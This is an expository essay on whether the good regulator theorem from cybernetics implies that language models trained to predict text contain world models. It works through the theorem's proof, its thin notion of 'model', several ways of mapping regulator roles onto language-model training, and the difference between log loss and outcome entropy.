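# Does the good regulator theorem apply to language models trained to predict text?

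## What does the good regulator theorem say, and what is a language model trained to do?

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a complex system well requires making a model of it, whether the system is the traffic around an airport or the temperature of a body. They inferred that a brain must model its environment, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) put the paper's citations at over 1,700, and Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reviewed it for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) found psychologists, neuroscientists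 and roboticists citing it as proof, or something near proof, that a good controller must contain an internal model.

Some researchers now extend the argument to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, give theoretical reasons to expect world models in such programs, a world model being internal structure that tracks the state of something outside the system and how it changes. Chief among their reasons is that optimal interaction with an environment would lead a system to encode a model of that environment, and for this they cite Conant and Ashby. (Their own evidence is experimental and does not depend on the theorem.) Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

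1. Every good regulator of a system is a model of that system.
2. A language model is very good at its task.
3. Therefore a language model contains a model of the world that its text describes.

The 2025 paper *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* sets the theorem aside as neither immediately useful nor relevant to neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Experimental results on whether language models learn world models are also mixed, so a proof that covered these models would be very useful. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate in which some studies report an emergent understanding of the world in language models and others find incoherent structure.

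As it stands, though, the argument is not valid. Step 2 does not mention regulation, and "is a model" in step 1 becomes "contains a model" in step 3. Repairing the argument requires showing that predicting text is a kind of regulation, and that "model" means the same thing in the theorem and the conclusion. Whether these claims hold depends on details missing from the paper's title.

### The hunter and the pheasant

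Conant and Ashby took their scheme from Gerd Sommerhoff, who had published it in 1950, and illustrated it with a hunter firing at a pheasant that flies past. The disturbance D is the source of variation: the bird comes now at one angle and now at another, the hunter stands differently from shot to shot, the wind and the light change. The regulated system S consists of everything in the dynamics of bird and gun outside the hunter's brain. The regulator R is the part that chooses, here the hunter's brain, and the same letter stands for the act chosen. The outcome Z is what results, a hit or a miss. A function ψ ties these together,

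Z = ψ(R, S),

so that an act and a state of the system leave only one possible outcome. The disturbance reaches the outcome through S, and a good hunter's aim varies with S in such a way that the shot hits anyway.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is low. They also considered two other criteria. The more obvious one is that the outcome falls in some set of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit the bird. The other, for outcomes on a numerical scale, is a small root-mean-square error. They chose entropy because it also applies where an observer can only classify outcomes and not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawl.

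Entropy is Shannon's measure, in bits, of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes z. Suppose the hunter hits half the time. Then H(Z) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. A hunter who hits nine times in ten has H(Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. For one who never misses it is 0.

The entropy of hit-or-miss outcomes is 0 for someone who always hits the target and also for someone who never does. Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not whether anyone wants it. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that scores very well because it reliably holds a room at 350°F. Thobani records a charitable reading, on which Conant and Ashby thought that the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range and that where the range should lie was a matter of choice.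 Even on that reading, success in the theorem means only low entropy.

### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby's proof rests on these assumptions:

- The states of S occur with a fixed probability distribution p(S). Slow drift does no harm, but then the best regulator drifts as well.
- A regulator is a conditional distribution p(R|S), which gives a probability to each act in each state. The regulator therefore has full access to the state.
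- R and S fix Z through ψ, with no further element of chance.
- Success means the lowest H(Z) that any choice of p(R|S) can achieve.
- Of two regulators with equally low H(Z), one that randomizes without need is unnecessarily complex, and the theorem does not cover it.

Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator with its own input, then switch without saying so to the mathematics of a different problem, in which the regulator observes the state S perfectly. They also assume, to keep the proof short, that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

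Given this setup, the theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimizes H(Z) is a deterministic function of S, so R = h(S) for some mapping h from states to acts.

The proof has two steps. Take a regulator with the lowest possible H(Z), and suppose that in some state s it sometimes does r₁, leading to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, leading to a different outcome z₂. Let z₁ be at least as probable overall as z₂. Now change the regulator so that in state s it does r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less. This moves some probability from z₂ to z₁ and changes no other outcome's probability. Entropy falls whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. If a and b are the two probabilities and a + b is constant, the derivative of −a log a − b log b with respect to a is log(b/a), which is negative once a exceeds b. So the changed regulator has a lower H(Z) than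 the lowest possible, which is a contradiction. Therefore, in any given state, all the acts that a best regulator performs lead to the same outcome.

The remaining kind of randomness is harmless, where a regulator chooses randomly between two acts with the same result. If the regulator always performs the same one instead, the outcomes do not change, so neither does H(Z). Making this change for every state gives a table with one act per state, which is the mapping h.

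A small example in the manner of Harwood's makes both steps visible. Let S have three equally likely states, let the regulator have three acts, and let ψ be as follows:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |
| r₃ | z₃ | z₂ | z₁ |

A regulator might do r₁ in state s₁, toss a fair coin to choose between r₁ and r₂ in s₂, and do r₂ in s₃. In s₂, r₁ gives z₂ and r₂ gives z₁. The probability of z₁ is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6 and that of z₂ is 1/6, so H(Z) is about 0.65 bits. Since z₁ is more likely, by the lemma the regulator can lower H(Z) by always doing r₂ in s₂. The outcome is then always z₁, and H(Z) is 0.

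If the regulator instead tosses its coin in s₃, to choose between r₂ and r₃, the outcome is z₁ either way. H(Z) stays at 0, and the randomness has no effect on the outcome. The regulator can remove the randomness by always choosing r₃ or always choosing r₂, and the theorem allows either. With r₃, each of the three states gets its own act, so an observer could read the state off the act. With r₂, states s₂ and s₃ get the same act, so an observer could not tell them apart from the act alone.

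The proof in the 1970 paper does not establish the "every" in its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed those as unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) counts this gap as a failure to prove the title. Thobani adds that a regulator without noise may not be simpler in any sense an engineer would care about, since building a device whose response is exact can take more work.

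### How little "model" means here

The theorem's only requirement for R to be a model of S is that R = h(S) for some function h. As Wentworth observed, a device that copies the state and passes it on qualifies, however complex the state is. A device that always does the same thing also qualifies, because h can be constant.

In Thobani's example of a constant regulator, a golfer putts on a green that slopes so that the ball always goes in, wherever the hole is and whatever angle from 60 to 120 degrees the golfer chooses for the putter. The simplest regulator always uses the same angle, say 63 degrees. It achieves perfect regulation and is a deterministic function of the hole's position, but it carries no information about where the hole is. This is a degenerate case, but the theorem has no condition that rules it out. The abstract of the 1970 paper describes the regulator as "isomorphic with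 the system being regulated", which is a much stronger claim than the existence of a mapping that may merge any number of states.

Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was hard to pin to one meaning. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, distorted maps and a subway plan, and found no natural boundary where models stop. They conceded that one might make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions. Yet in their closing discussion they declared it beyond question that the brain models its environment, and later readers have accepted that claim. Thobani cites a 2013 paper by Seligman and colleagues that invokes the theorem to support internal representations that can simulate possible futures, but R = h(S) does not involve simulation. *General agents contain world models*, a 2025 paper that proves a different theorem about goal-directed agents, states that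 the 1970 result yields a deterministic policy and that such a policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

The word "contains" raises a further difficulty, because the proof concerns only which act goes with which state, not how the regulator selects the act. Wentworth describes a best regulator without needless noise as *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it, but the regulator itself need not reconstruct the state. A three-line lookup table and an elaborate simulation would both work for the example above, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Wentworth also gives extra conditions under which a regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model, and any serious case for language models will have to start from a result of that kind.

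### Thermostats and closed loops

Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators by how they get their information. A cause-controlled regulator gets it directly from the disturbance, while an error-controlled regulator gets it only through the disturbance's effects. They illustrated both with a cow, which keeps its blood at a steady temperature. When the blood cools, a centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is error control, because the blood has to cool first. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive temperature recorder in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature rises without falling first. The regulation is then cause-controlled, because the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and acts before an error occurs.

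Cause control can in principle reduce the entropy H(Z) to zero, but error control can't, because some variation has to get through before there is anything to correct. Conant and Ashby called error control primitive and demonstrably inferior. They said they would deal with cause control, but in their comments after the proof they extended the theorem to both.

Most engineered control is of the inferior sort. In the discussion below Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objected to using a thermostat to illustrate the theorem. An ordinary room thermostat measures Z, the temperature of the room, rather than S, the weather and whatever else is warming or cooling the room. An arrow therefore runs from Z back to R, and none runs from S to R. This makes the arrangement a closed loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Kennaway concluded that the theorem does not apply to thermostats,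 or to any other control system that senses the variable it controls. He also denied that better control requires a model. Precision temperature control, he argued, needs only a PID controller, which computes its action from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change, and he found no sign of a model in the manual of one such device.

Harwood replied that the diagram shows a single time step. He said a loop can be drawn without a circle, as a chain of such diagrams showing the temperature and the controller's state at successive moments. Kennaway objected that time is continuous for a room thermostat, and that a chain of indefinite length is manageable only because it repeats, so using one still amounts to reasoning about a cycle.

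Harwood has the better case on how to draw the graph. Researchers routinely unroll such loops, and Virgo and colleagues begin by laying out an agent and its environment in discrete steps. But unrolling removes the cycle without adding the missing arrow. In the unrolled thermostat, the act at step 2 depends on the temperature at step 1, whereas the theorem requires it to depend on the state at step 2. These are equivalent only if the earlier temperature reveals the later state, which it does not if someone opens a window just after the reading. Kennaway is therefore right about the thermostat for the theorem as Conant and Ashby proved it.

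Whether the thermostat still has a model is a separate dispute, and the answer again depends on the definition of "model". One reader of Kennaway's earlier essay *Without models* replied that the thermometer's state corresponds to the temperature outside it, which is enough to count as a model under a broad definition.

### Next-token training

In its first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, a task that looks quite unlike shooting or heating. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context C is the text so far, and X is the token that follows it in the training data. Given C, the model produces a forecast q, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where an effective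 model puts high probability on "sun" and much lower probability on unrelated words. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines a model as a map from any sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one, sometimes with a limit on how many preceding tokens the forecast may depend on.

Training scores the forecast by log loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "sun" a probability of 0.8 and the next token is "sun", the loss for that token is −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits. If the model had given "sun" only 0.01, the loss would be about 6.6 bits. Teoh and colleagues call this quantity cross-entropy and write it as the expected value of −log p(Xₜ₊₁ | hₜ), where hₜ is the network's internal state after processing the first t tokens. An optimization procedure then changes the network's parameters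 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this on more text. No forecast can bring the average down to zero, because log loss is the sum of two terms and one of them depends only on the text.

During training, the contexts come from recorded text, so a language model is a passive predictor, meaning that its forecasts have no effect on the data it is scored on. Suppose that, early in training, the model gives "Moon" a probability of 0.9 as the continuation of the sentence about the Earth. It incurs a large loss, but the next context still reads "The Earth revolves around the sun", because that is what the author wrote. But when somebody uses the finished model to write, a program draws a token from the forecast, appends it to the context and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes its input.

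Developers train the models that people use in 2026 well beyond text prediction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a marked acceleration in capabilities to 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories began to focus more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and its training rewards the results, so the act and the outcome are easy to identify. A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, is the harder case and the one that the extended argument requires.

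## What would be the regulated system, the disturbance and the outcome?

To apply the theorem to a base model, we have to decide what R, S, D and Z are. Besides the function ψ, Conant and Ashby use two mappings: the disturbance determines both the state of the system (φ: D → S) and the regulator's act (ρ: D → R). The hunter and the pheasant fit these roles easily. A next-token predictor can fit them in at least five ways, and researchers have published versions of most of these, though usually while considering some other part of control theory.

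The table lists all five. "Weights" are the network's adjustable parameters, and a "batch" is the sample of text that the training software uses for one adjustment.

| | Forecast as the act | Emitted token as the act | Training algorithm as regulator | Prompter as regulator | Author as regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act (R) | the forecast q | the token added to the text | the change to the weights | the prompt | the author's words |
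| System (S) | the next token X | the text so far | the weights before the change, and the next batch | the language model and the passage it has to continue | the situation the author wants to influence |
| Disturbance (D) | whatever led the writer to that token | whatever produced the text so far | the random draw of data | whatever determines the passage | whatever upsets that situation |
| Outcome (Z) | the score, −log q(X) | the lengthened text | the loss on the next batch | the model's output | what happens after the author's words |
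| Does the act change Z? | yes | yes | yes | yes | the author's act does, the model's copy does not |
| Does R have access to S? | no, only to the context | yes | to the weights, not to the next batch | to the passage, and sometimes to the model's weights | usually in part |
| Is p(S) fixed? | yes, for a fixed body of text | only for the first token | no | yes, for a fixed source of passages | roughly, at best |
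| Is low entropy the aim? | no, a low average score is | no | no, a low average loss is | only if the prompter wants the same output every time | sometimes |
| What would follow from the theorem? | with access to X, q would be a function of X | the token is a function of the text, and any function will do | the change is a function of the weights and the data | the prompt is a function of the passage and the model | the author's words are a function of the situation |

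### The forecast as the act

The most natural assignment treats the forecast q as the act and the next token X as the state of the system. The outcome is the score, Z = −log q(X), and the disturbance D is whatever led the writer to that token. D can include much of the writer's thinking. *quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that predicting a story somebody is making up means modelling the thoughts behind it, since those thoughts determine the next word. This argument is about the limit of performance, which the post concedes existing methods may never come close to.

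A predictor in training could still be a regulator even though its forecasts don't affect the text, because the regulator in Conant and Ashby's diagram doesn't affect S either. Only D feeds into S, and R comes in afterwards, through ψ. A hunter's aim affects whether the shot hits, but not how the bird flies or the wind blows. In the same way, a forecast affects the score but not the next token.

A predictor's passivity is not a good reason to exclude it from the theorem. Passivity matters over several steps, because it rules out a closed loop like the thermostat's, but the theorem concerns a single step and does not use feedback between steps.

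A better reason is that the regulator in the theorem can respond differently to every state, whereas a language model has to produce its forecast before the next token arrives. Suppose two training documents open with the words "The coin came up", and one continues with "heads" and the other with "tails". A regulator with access to S could score perfectly by putting probability 1 on the right word each time, but it would be copying the answer rather than predicting it. The network receives the same four words in both cases, so it gives the same forecast in both, whatever its weights.

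One might try to restore access by letting S be the context, since the network receives all of it. But then R and S no longer fix Z. Given those four words and a particular forecast, the score still depends on which word follows, and the theorem has no room for chance at that point. So if the state is the next token, the regulator lacks access to it, and if the state is the context, ψ is not a function. Both premises hold only if one also changes the outcome, from the actual score to the expected one:

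Z = −Σ p(x|C) log₂ q(x|C),

where p(x|C) is the probability that token x follows context C in the data, and the sum runs over all tokens. The context and the forecast do fix this number. The theorem now applies, and what follows from it is that the simplest entropy-minimizing forecaster makes its forecast a deterministic function of the context.

The outcome also differs in kind from the hunter's. A hit or a miss is an event in a field that happens whether or not anyone records it, whereas −log q(X) is a number that training software computes from a forecast and a token. If developers chose another scoring rule, every outcome would change even though the text, its writer and the things it describes stayed the same. Developers also want this number to be low, and low entropy would only make it predictable. And even if every premise held, R would be a "model" of the next token or of the context,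 not of the Earth and the sun, as the argument about language models requires.

### A conclusion that holds before training

The theorem's conclusion, that the forecast is a deterministic function of the context, already follows from how a neural network is defined. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) defines a neural network as a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. Each function is a chain of simpler ones. In classification, which includes predicting the next token, the last function in the chain turns a list of numbers u₁, u₂, … into probabilities by the softmax rule, pᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ). No step in the chain is random, so with the same weights, the same context always gives the same forecast.

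A network's forecast is a deterministic function of the context whatever its weights are. This is true of an untrained network with random weights, whose forecasts are worthless, and of a network trained on text with the words shuffled. Because good and useless networks share this property, it cannot be evidence of what a network has learned in training.

Determinism was a real result for Conant and Ashby because their candidates included regulators that randomize, which their proof eliminates. A network doesn't randomize its forecast. The forecast consists of probabilities, but giving "heads 0.5, tails 0.5" is one definite act. Randomness enters when a program draws a token from the finished forecast. (Developers sometimes also add noise to the network during training, but they can switch it off.) *General agents contain world models* dismisses a deterministic policy as evidence that an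 agent has a model. Determinism is even weaker evidence in a network, because it comes from how engineers build networks and not from success at the task.

### The emitted token as the act

Suppose instead that the act is the token that the program draws and appends to the text. The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) describes the whole sequence of tokens so far as a language model's state and the choice of one more token as its only available action. The transition to the next state appends that token. Dubois concludes that language models are a special case of world models, where the "world" is the set of all token sequences. As Dubois points out, the transition rule is trivial, so the only substantive part of this description is how the model chooses each token.

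In the theorem's terms, S is the text so far, R is the added token and Z is the lengthened text. This fits much better than the forecast did, because the model has access to the whole text, and the text and the token together determine the lengthened text exactly. For the first token at least, p(S) can also be fixed, because the text comes from outside the model.

Working out the entropy shows how little the good fit is worth. Anyone who has the lengthened text can recover both S and R from it, since the last token is R and the rest is S. Z therefore carries the same information as the pair:

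H(Z) = H(S, R) = H(S) + H(R|S).

The regulator does not affect H(S). The other term, H(R|S), is the average entropy of the token given the text, which is zero when the choice is deterministic and positive otherwise. So the best regulators are the deterministic ones, as Conant and Ashby proved, and all of them are equally good. A program that always picks the model's most probable token is optimal, and so is one that outputs "the" after every text.

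This result depends on counting the whole text as the outcome. If a user cares only whether the text answers a question, many texts lead to the same outcome, and some tokens regulate it better than others. But that aim comes from the user and is not part of log loss. A model that matches human writing has to vary its choice of token wherever human writers vary.

The assignment also describes the wrong period, because during pretraining the model writes no text and the contexts come from recorded text. This is usually called teacher forcing, and *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes it in control terms as a dead-beat correction, one that drives the whole error to zero in a single step. The paper classes pretraining as open-loop because the correct text completely overrides the model's text, so an error at one step has no influence on the next. p(S) depends on the model's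 own earlier choices only when a finished model writes text.

### The training algorithm as the regulator

One component does respond to results during pretraining, namely the optimization procedure, which adjusts the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, draw this rule, gradient descent, as a good regulator in a diagram. *Feedback Control for Online Training of Neural Networks* (2019) takes an image-recognition network as the plant, which is the engineers' word for the thing under control, and treats the training data as the disturbance.

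Control theorists disagree on whether training is feedback because they define time differently. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call training an open-loop design problem. They treat the layers of the network as time steps, the activity passed from layer to layer as the state, and the weights as the input that steers it. The control is open-loop because the weights do not respond to the activity as it passes. Amo Alonso and Pavone measure time in training steps and treat the weights as the state, so they call the weight update a feedback loop, the slowest in a hierarchy. Both descriptions are correct under their own definitions of time, but the theorem, if it applies here at all, has to be applied over training steps, where the weight update responds to the loss.

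S can be the weights before a change together with the batch that will supply the next measurement of loss. R is then the change to the weights, D is the draw of data, and Z is the loss on that next batch. The network itself cannot be S, because the regulator does not choose S, and a training algorithm chooses the network's weights. The algorithm has access to only part of S, because it computes the change from the batch it has already drawn. Like the thermostat, it works by error control. p(S) is also not fixed, because every change to the weights alters the state from which the next change starts. Conant and Ashby allow for slow drift in p(S), but the weights change fast early in training.

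If one waives all this, it follows from the theorem that the change is a deterministic function of the weights and the data. The formula above already makes it one. (Many training programs also keep a running average of past gradients, in which case the change depends on that as well.)

The more serious problem is that if the training algorithm is R, any model the theorem guarantees belongs to the algorithm and not to the network. The same few lines of optimization code can train one network on chemistry papers and another on sea shanties, and those lines contain nothing about either subject.

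Gradient methods can in fact control a system while knowing remarkably little about what disturbs it. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) considers a plant that settles, for a given input u, to the output y = h(u) + d, where d is an unknown disturbance. The aim is to minimize a cost Φ(y). The controller adjusts u continuously at the rate

−ε ∇h(u)ᵀ ∇Φ(y)ᵀ,

where ε is a small constant. This requires ∇h, the sensitivity of the output to the input, but no explicit knowledge of h and no estimate of d. Since the controller measures y, which already includes d, it comes to rest only at a critical point of the cost, whatever d happens to be, though the plant must settle quickly for this to work. One may call ∇h a model if one likes. It is a model of how the plant responds and contains nothing about the disturbance.

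Conant and Ashby expected a brain to form its models by learning, and they wrote that successful regulation implies that a model was either built explicitly or developed as the regulator improved. But their proof compares finished regulators and does not include learning.

Alicea and colleagues also offer another reading, in which R is the model of the world and S is the training dataset. If the trained weights are the act, the theorem's conclusion is that the weights are a function of the dataset. That is true of every training run, good or bad, once the developers fix the random numbers it uses. Alicea and colleagues want a stronger result, a one-to-one mapping between the states of R and the states of S, but the theorem does not provide it, since h may send any number of states to the same act. They use the theorem as an analogy, and at one point describe it as "an abstract analogy to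 intelligence".

### The language model as the regulated system

Much of the work that applies control theory to language models treats the model as the system being regulated, not as the regulator. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe both roles. When a generative model drives a robot, they treat the model as controlling its environment, but when it converses, the environment is a person who is trying to control the model. *When control meets large language models*, a survey of the field by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), lists three ways to steer a model's output: choosing its input, editing its parameters and intervening on its internal activity.

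In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) formalize the prompting case. The state of the system is the sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the user adds a token to the end of the sequence or, if the user adds nothing, the model generates one. An output is *reachable* from a starting text if some prompt leads the model to produce it. They exclude the trivial case in which the user types the desired output. They took starting texts from Wikipedia, placed a prompt in front of each, and used search algorithms to look for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token come next.

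Bhargava and colleagues tested three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The token that came next in the article was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most probable next tokens were reachable at least 85% of the time. Some of a model's least probable tokens became its most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. They infer that a prompter may be able to reach a token even when its cross-entropy loss is high.

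Related papers use different outcomes and settings. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) studies whether a user can bring a model almost surely to a particular *meaning*, counting all sentences with that meaning as one outcome. *GenCtrl* (2026) covers models that produce images as well as text. It treats a whole dialogue as a control process and estimates from samples which outputs are reachable, but does not address how to choose the input.

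The theorem is about entropy, the spread of the outcomes that a given prompter achieves. None of these works is about that, and reachability concerns only what some prompt could achieve. But we can easily add an aim that fits the theorem. Suppose a prompter wants "yes" to be the next word whatever the passage. Then S is the passage and the model, R is the prompt, and Z is the next token. If the program always takes the model's most probable token, as Bhargava and colleagues assume for much of their analysis, R and S determine Z. The prompter can read the passage, and the best search algorithms also use gradients from inside the model. The passages come from a fixed source, and since the prompter wants the same word every time, success means that Z has an entropy of zero.

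The premises hold about as well here as they do anywhere, so the simplest optimal prompter acts as a deterministic function of the passage and the model, a table with one prompt for each passage. The prompter is therefore a model of the language model, in the theorem's thin sense of "model". The extended argument needs the language model to do the modelling, so this assignment doesn't support it, even though it suits the theorem best.

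### The author as the regulator

People often write or speak to control something. For example, a harbour pilot gives a helmsman steering orders as wind and current push a ship about. The pilot's words are R, the ship and the water are S, gusts and eddies are D, and the ship's position in the channel is Z. If the pilot can observe everything relevant and wants the ship in the same place in the channel on every passage, the theorem plausibly applies, and the simplest optimal pilot's orders are a deterministic function of the ship's situation.

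Now suppose a transcript of the pilot's orders ends up in the training data. The language model learns to predict the pilot's words, but its predictions don't steer the ship, and the voyage ended long ago. The model also lacks whatever the pilot could see from the bridge but didn't mention. The theorem is about the pilot and implies nothing about a system that learns to reproduce the pilot's words. How much such a system could learn about ships depends on how much information about S the transcript contains.

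Control engineers call this arrangement imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. Amo Alonso and Pavone apply the term to a later stage of training, in which developers show the model examples of good responses. They note that this training fits the expert's recorded actions, not the consequences of the learner's own actions. Pretraining uses the same loss on a far larger and less selective body of text. Many of the people who wrote that text are bad regulators, and many are not regulating anything. Novelists, for example, don't usually aim for the most predictable outcome.

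### Who applies the theorem to neural networks?

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set the theorem aside because they consider its premises unrealistic. They still call the spirit of Conant and Ashby's work inspirational and use its idea that a model is an isomorphism as a point of reference. They do not list the premises they doubt, but access to S is a good candidate. That premise fails for the forecast, the assignment closest to pretraining.

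Li and colleagues replace the theorem with a definition based on the network's internal activity. A network contains a model of some feature of the world if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute that feature from the activity. For example, other researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues call such a model *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute the feature directly from the input. This excludes cases where the feature was already easy to read from the input and the network only preserved it. They also do not infer a model from good performance. A program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The theorem's conclusion would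 count the lookup table as a model.

Writers who are more optimistic about applying the theorem to AI tend not to specify R, S, D and Z for next-token training. Tehenan and colleagues cite it for systems that interact optimally with an environment, which a base model in training does not do. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the running context as the state of the system, the language model's rule for choosing actions as the regulator, and the results returned by software tools as the feedback. But it is about agents that carry out long tasks, and the six laws of cybernetics it applies do not include the good regulator theorem.

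*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports that some people argue that a machine able to regulate its environment must contain a model of it, and that containing such a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. The paper rejects this argument because a necessary condition for regulation is not a sufficient condition for consciousness. The objection is sound, but the paper concedes too much by accepting that regulation requires an internal model, which the 1970 proof does not establish.

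Readers of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* have applied the theorem most directly to trained networks. One concluded in the comments that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. This reader relied on Wentworth's repaired theorem, which, unlike Conant and Ashby's version, separates the data a system learns from, the information it keeps and the task it is given later.

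## Is lowering prediction loss the same as lowering the entropy of an outcome?

Log loss and H(Z) are easy to confuse, because both are averages of minus a logarithm and both come out in bits. For a single context, log loss is

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x),

and entropy is the same sum with p in place of q. A regulator lowers H(Z) by changing p, because its acts help to decide which outcomes occur. A passive predictor can change only q.

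### The part of the loss that training can remove

Take one context c, and let p(x|c) be the true probability that token x comes next. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(x|c) inside the sum splits the loss in two:

−Σ p(x|c) log₂ q(x|c) = −Σ p(x|c) log₂ p(x|c) + Σ p(x|c) log₂ [p(x|c) / q(x|c)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token in that context. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth, which is the number of extra bits a forecaster loses by reporting q when p is correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over contexts gives

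log loss = H(X|C) + average divergence of q from p.

The conditional entropy H(X|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context and all the true probabilities. Changing the network's weights does not affect it. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) split the loss the same way for whole texts and grade a model by how far its loss is above the minimum.

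H(X|C) does fall if engineers let the model read more of the text before each prediction. Language models can be used to study this fall because the divergence is never negative, which makes a model's loss on real text an upper bound on the text's conditional entropy. For an ideal predictor the two are equal, as *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess at text, and thought that it levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models and found that in many kinds of text it keeps falling to at least 10,000 characters. The longer context gives the model more information but doesn't make the writer any more regular.

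OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its base models on a set of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. None of this fall came from the code becoming more predictable, because every model was tested on the same code. The newer models' predictions are closer to the truth, and some of the models may also have had more context to work with.

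### Why the best forecast reports the true spread

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster who believes in some distribution can't expect a lower penalty by reporting a different one. A rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The idea came from meteorology, where Brier proposed a rule in 1950 that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

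Log loss is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel also give a theorem for forecasts that depend on a context. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecast matches the true conditional distribution in every context with nonzero probability.

Plenty of natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the text records the tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the forecaster gives 1 a probability f. If the penalty is the plain distance between f and the result, its expected value is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f, or 0.7 − 0.4f. This keeps falling as f rises, so the best report is f = 1, and a forecaster gains by pretending to be certain. Log loss has the opposite effect:

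| Probability the forecast gives to 1 | Log loss, in bits per toss | Entropy of tosses drawn from the forecast, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.469 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

If a coin lands 1 with probability 0.7, the best forecast for 1 is 0.7. Its expected loss is 0.881 bits, which equals the conditional entropy H(X|C). If a program uses this forecast to generate new tosses, they have the same entropy as the coin's own. A program that always outputs 1 has zero output entropy, the lowest any regulator could achieve, but predicting 1 with certainty incurs an infinite loss the first time the coin lands 0.

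Improving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers both the loss and the entropy of the output, so the two can fall together early in training, when a network's forecasts are nearly uniform. Raising the forecast above 0.7 lowers the entropy further but increases the loss. An overconfident network that starts at 0.9 would therefore have to raise the entropy of its output from 0.469 bits to 0.881 bits to minimize its loss.

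The infinite penalty is specific to log loss, but other strictly proper scoring rules rank the two forecasts the same way. Brier's rule squares the distance between the forecast and the result, so for an event with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. Every proper rule has its own entropy, which is the expected penalty for forecasting the true probabilities, and its own divergence, which is the extra expected penalty for any other forecast. Under any strictly proper rule, the best forecast of a variable source therefore includes the source's variation.

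### Making the error the outcome

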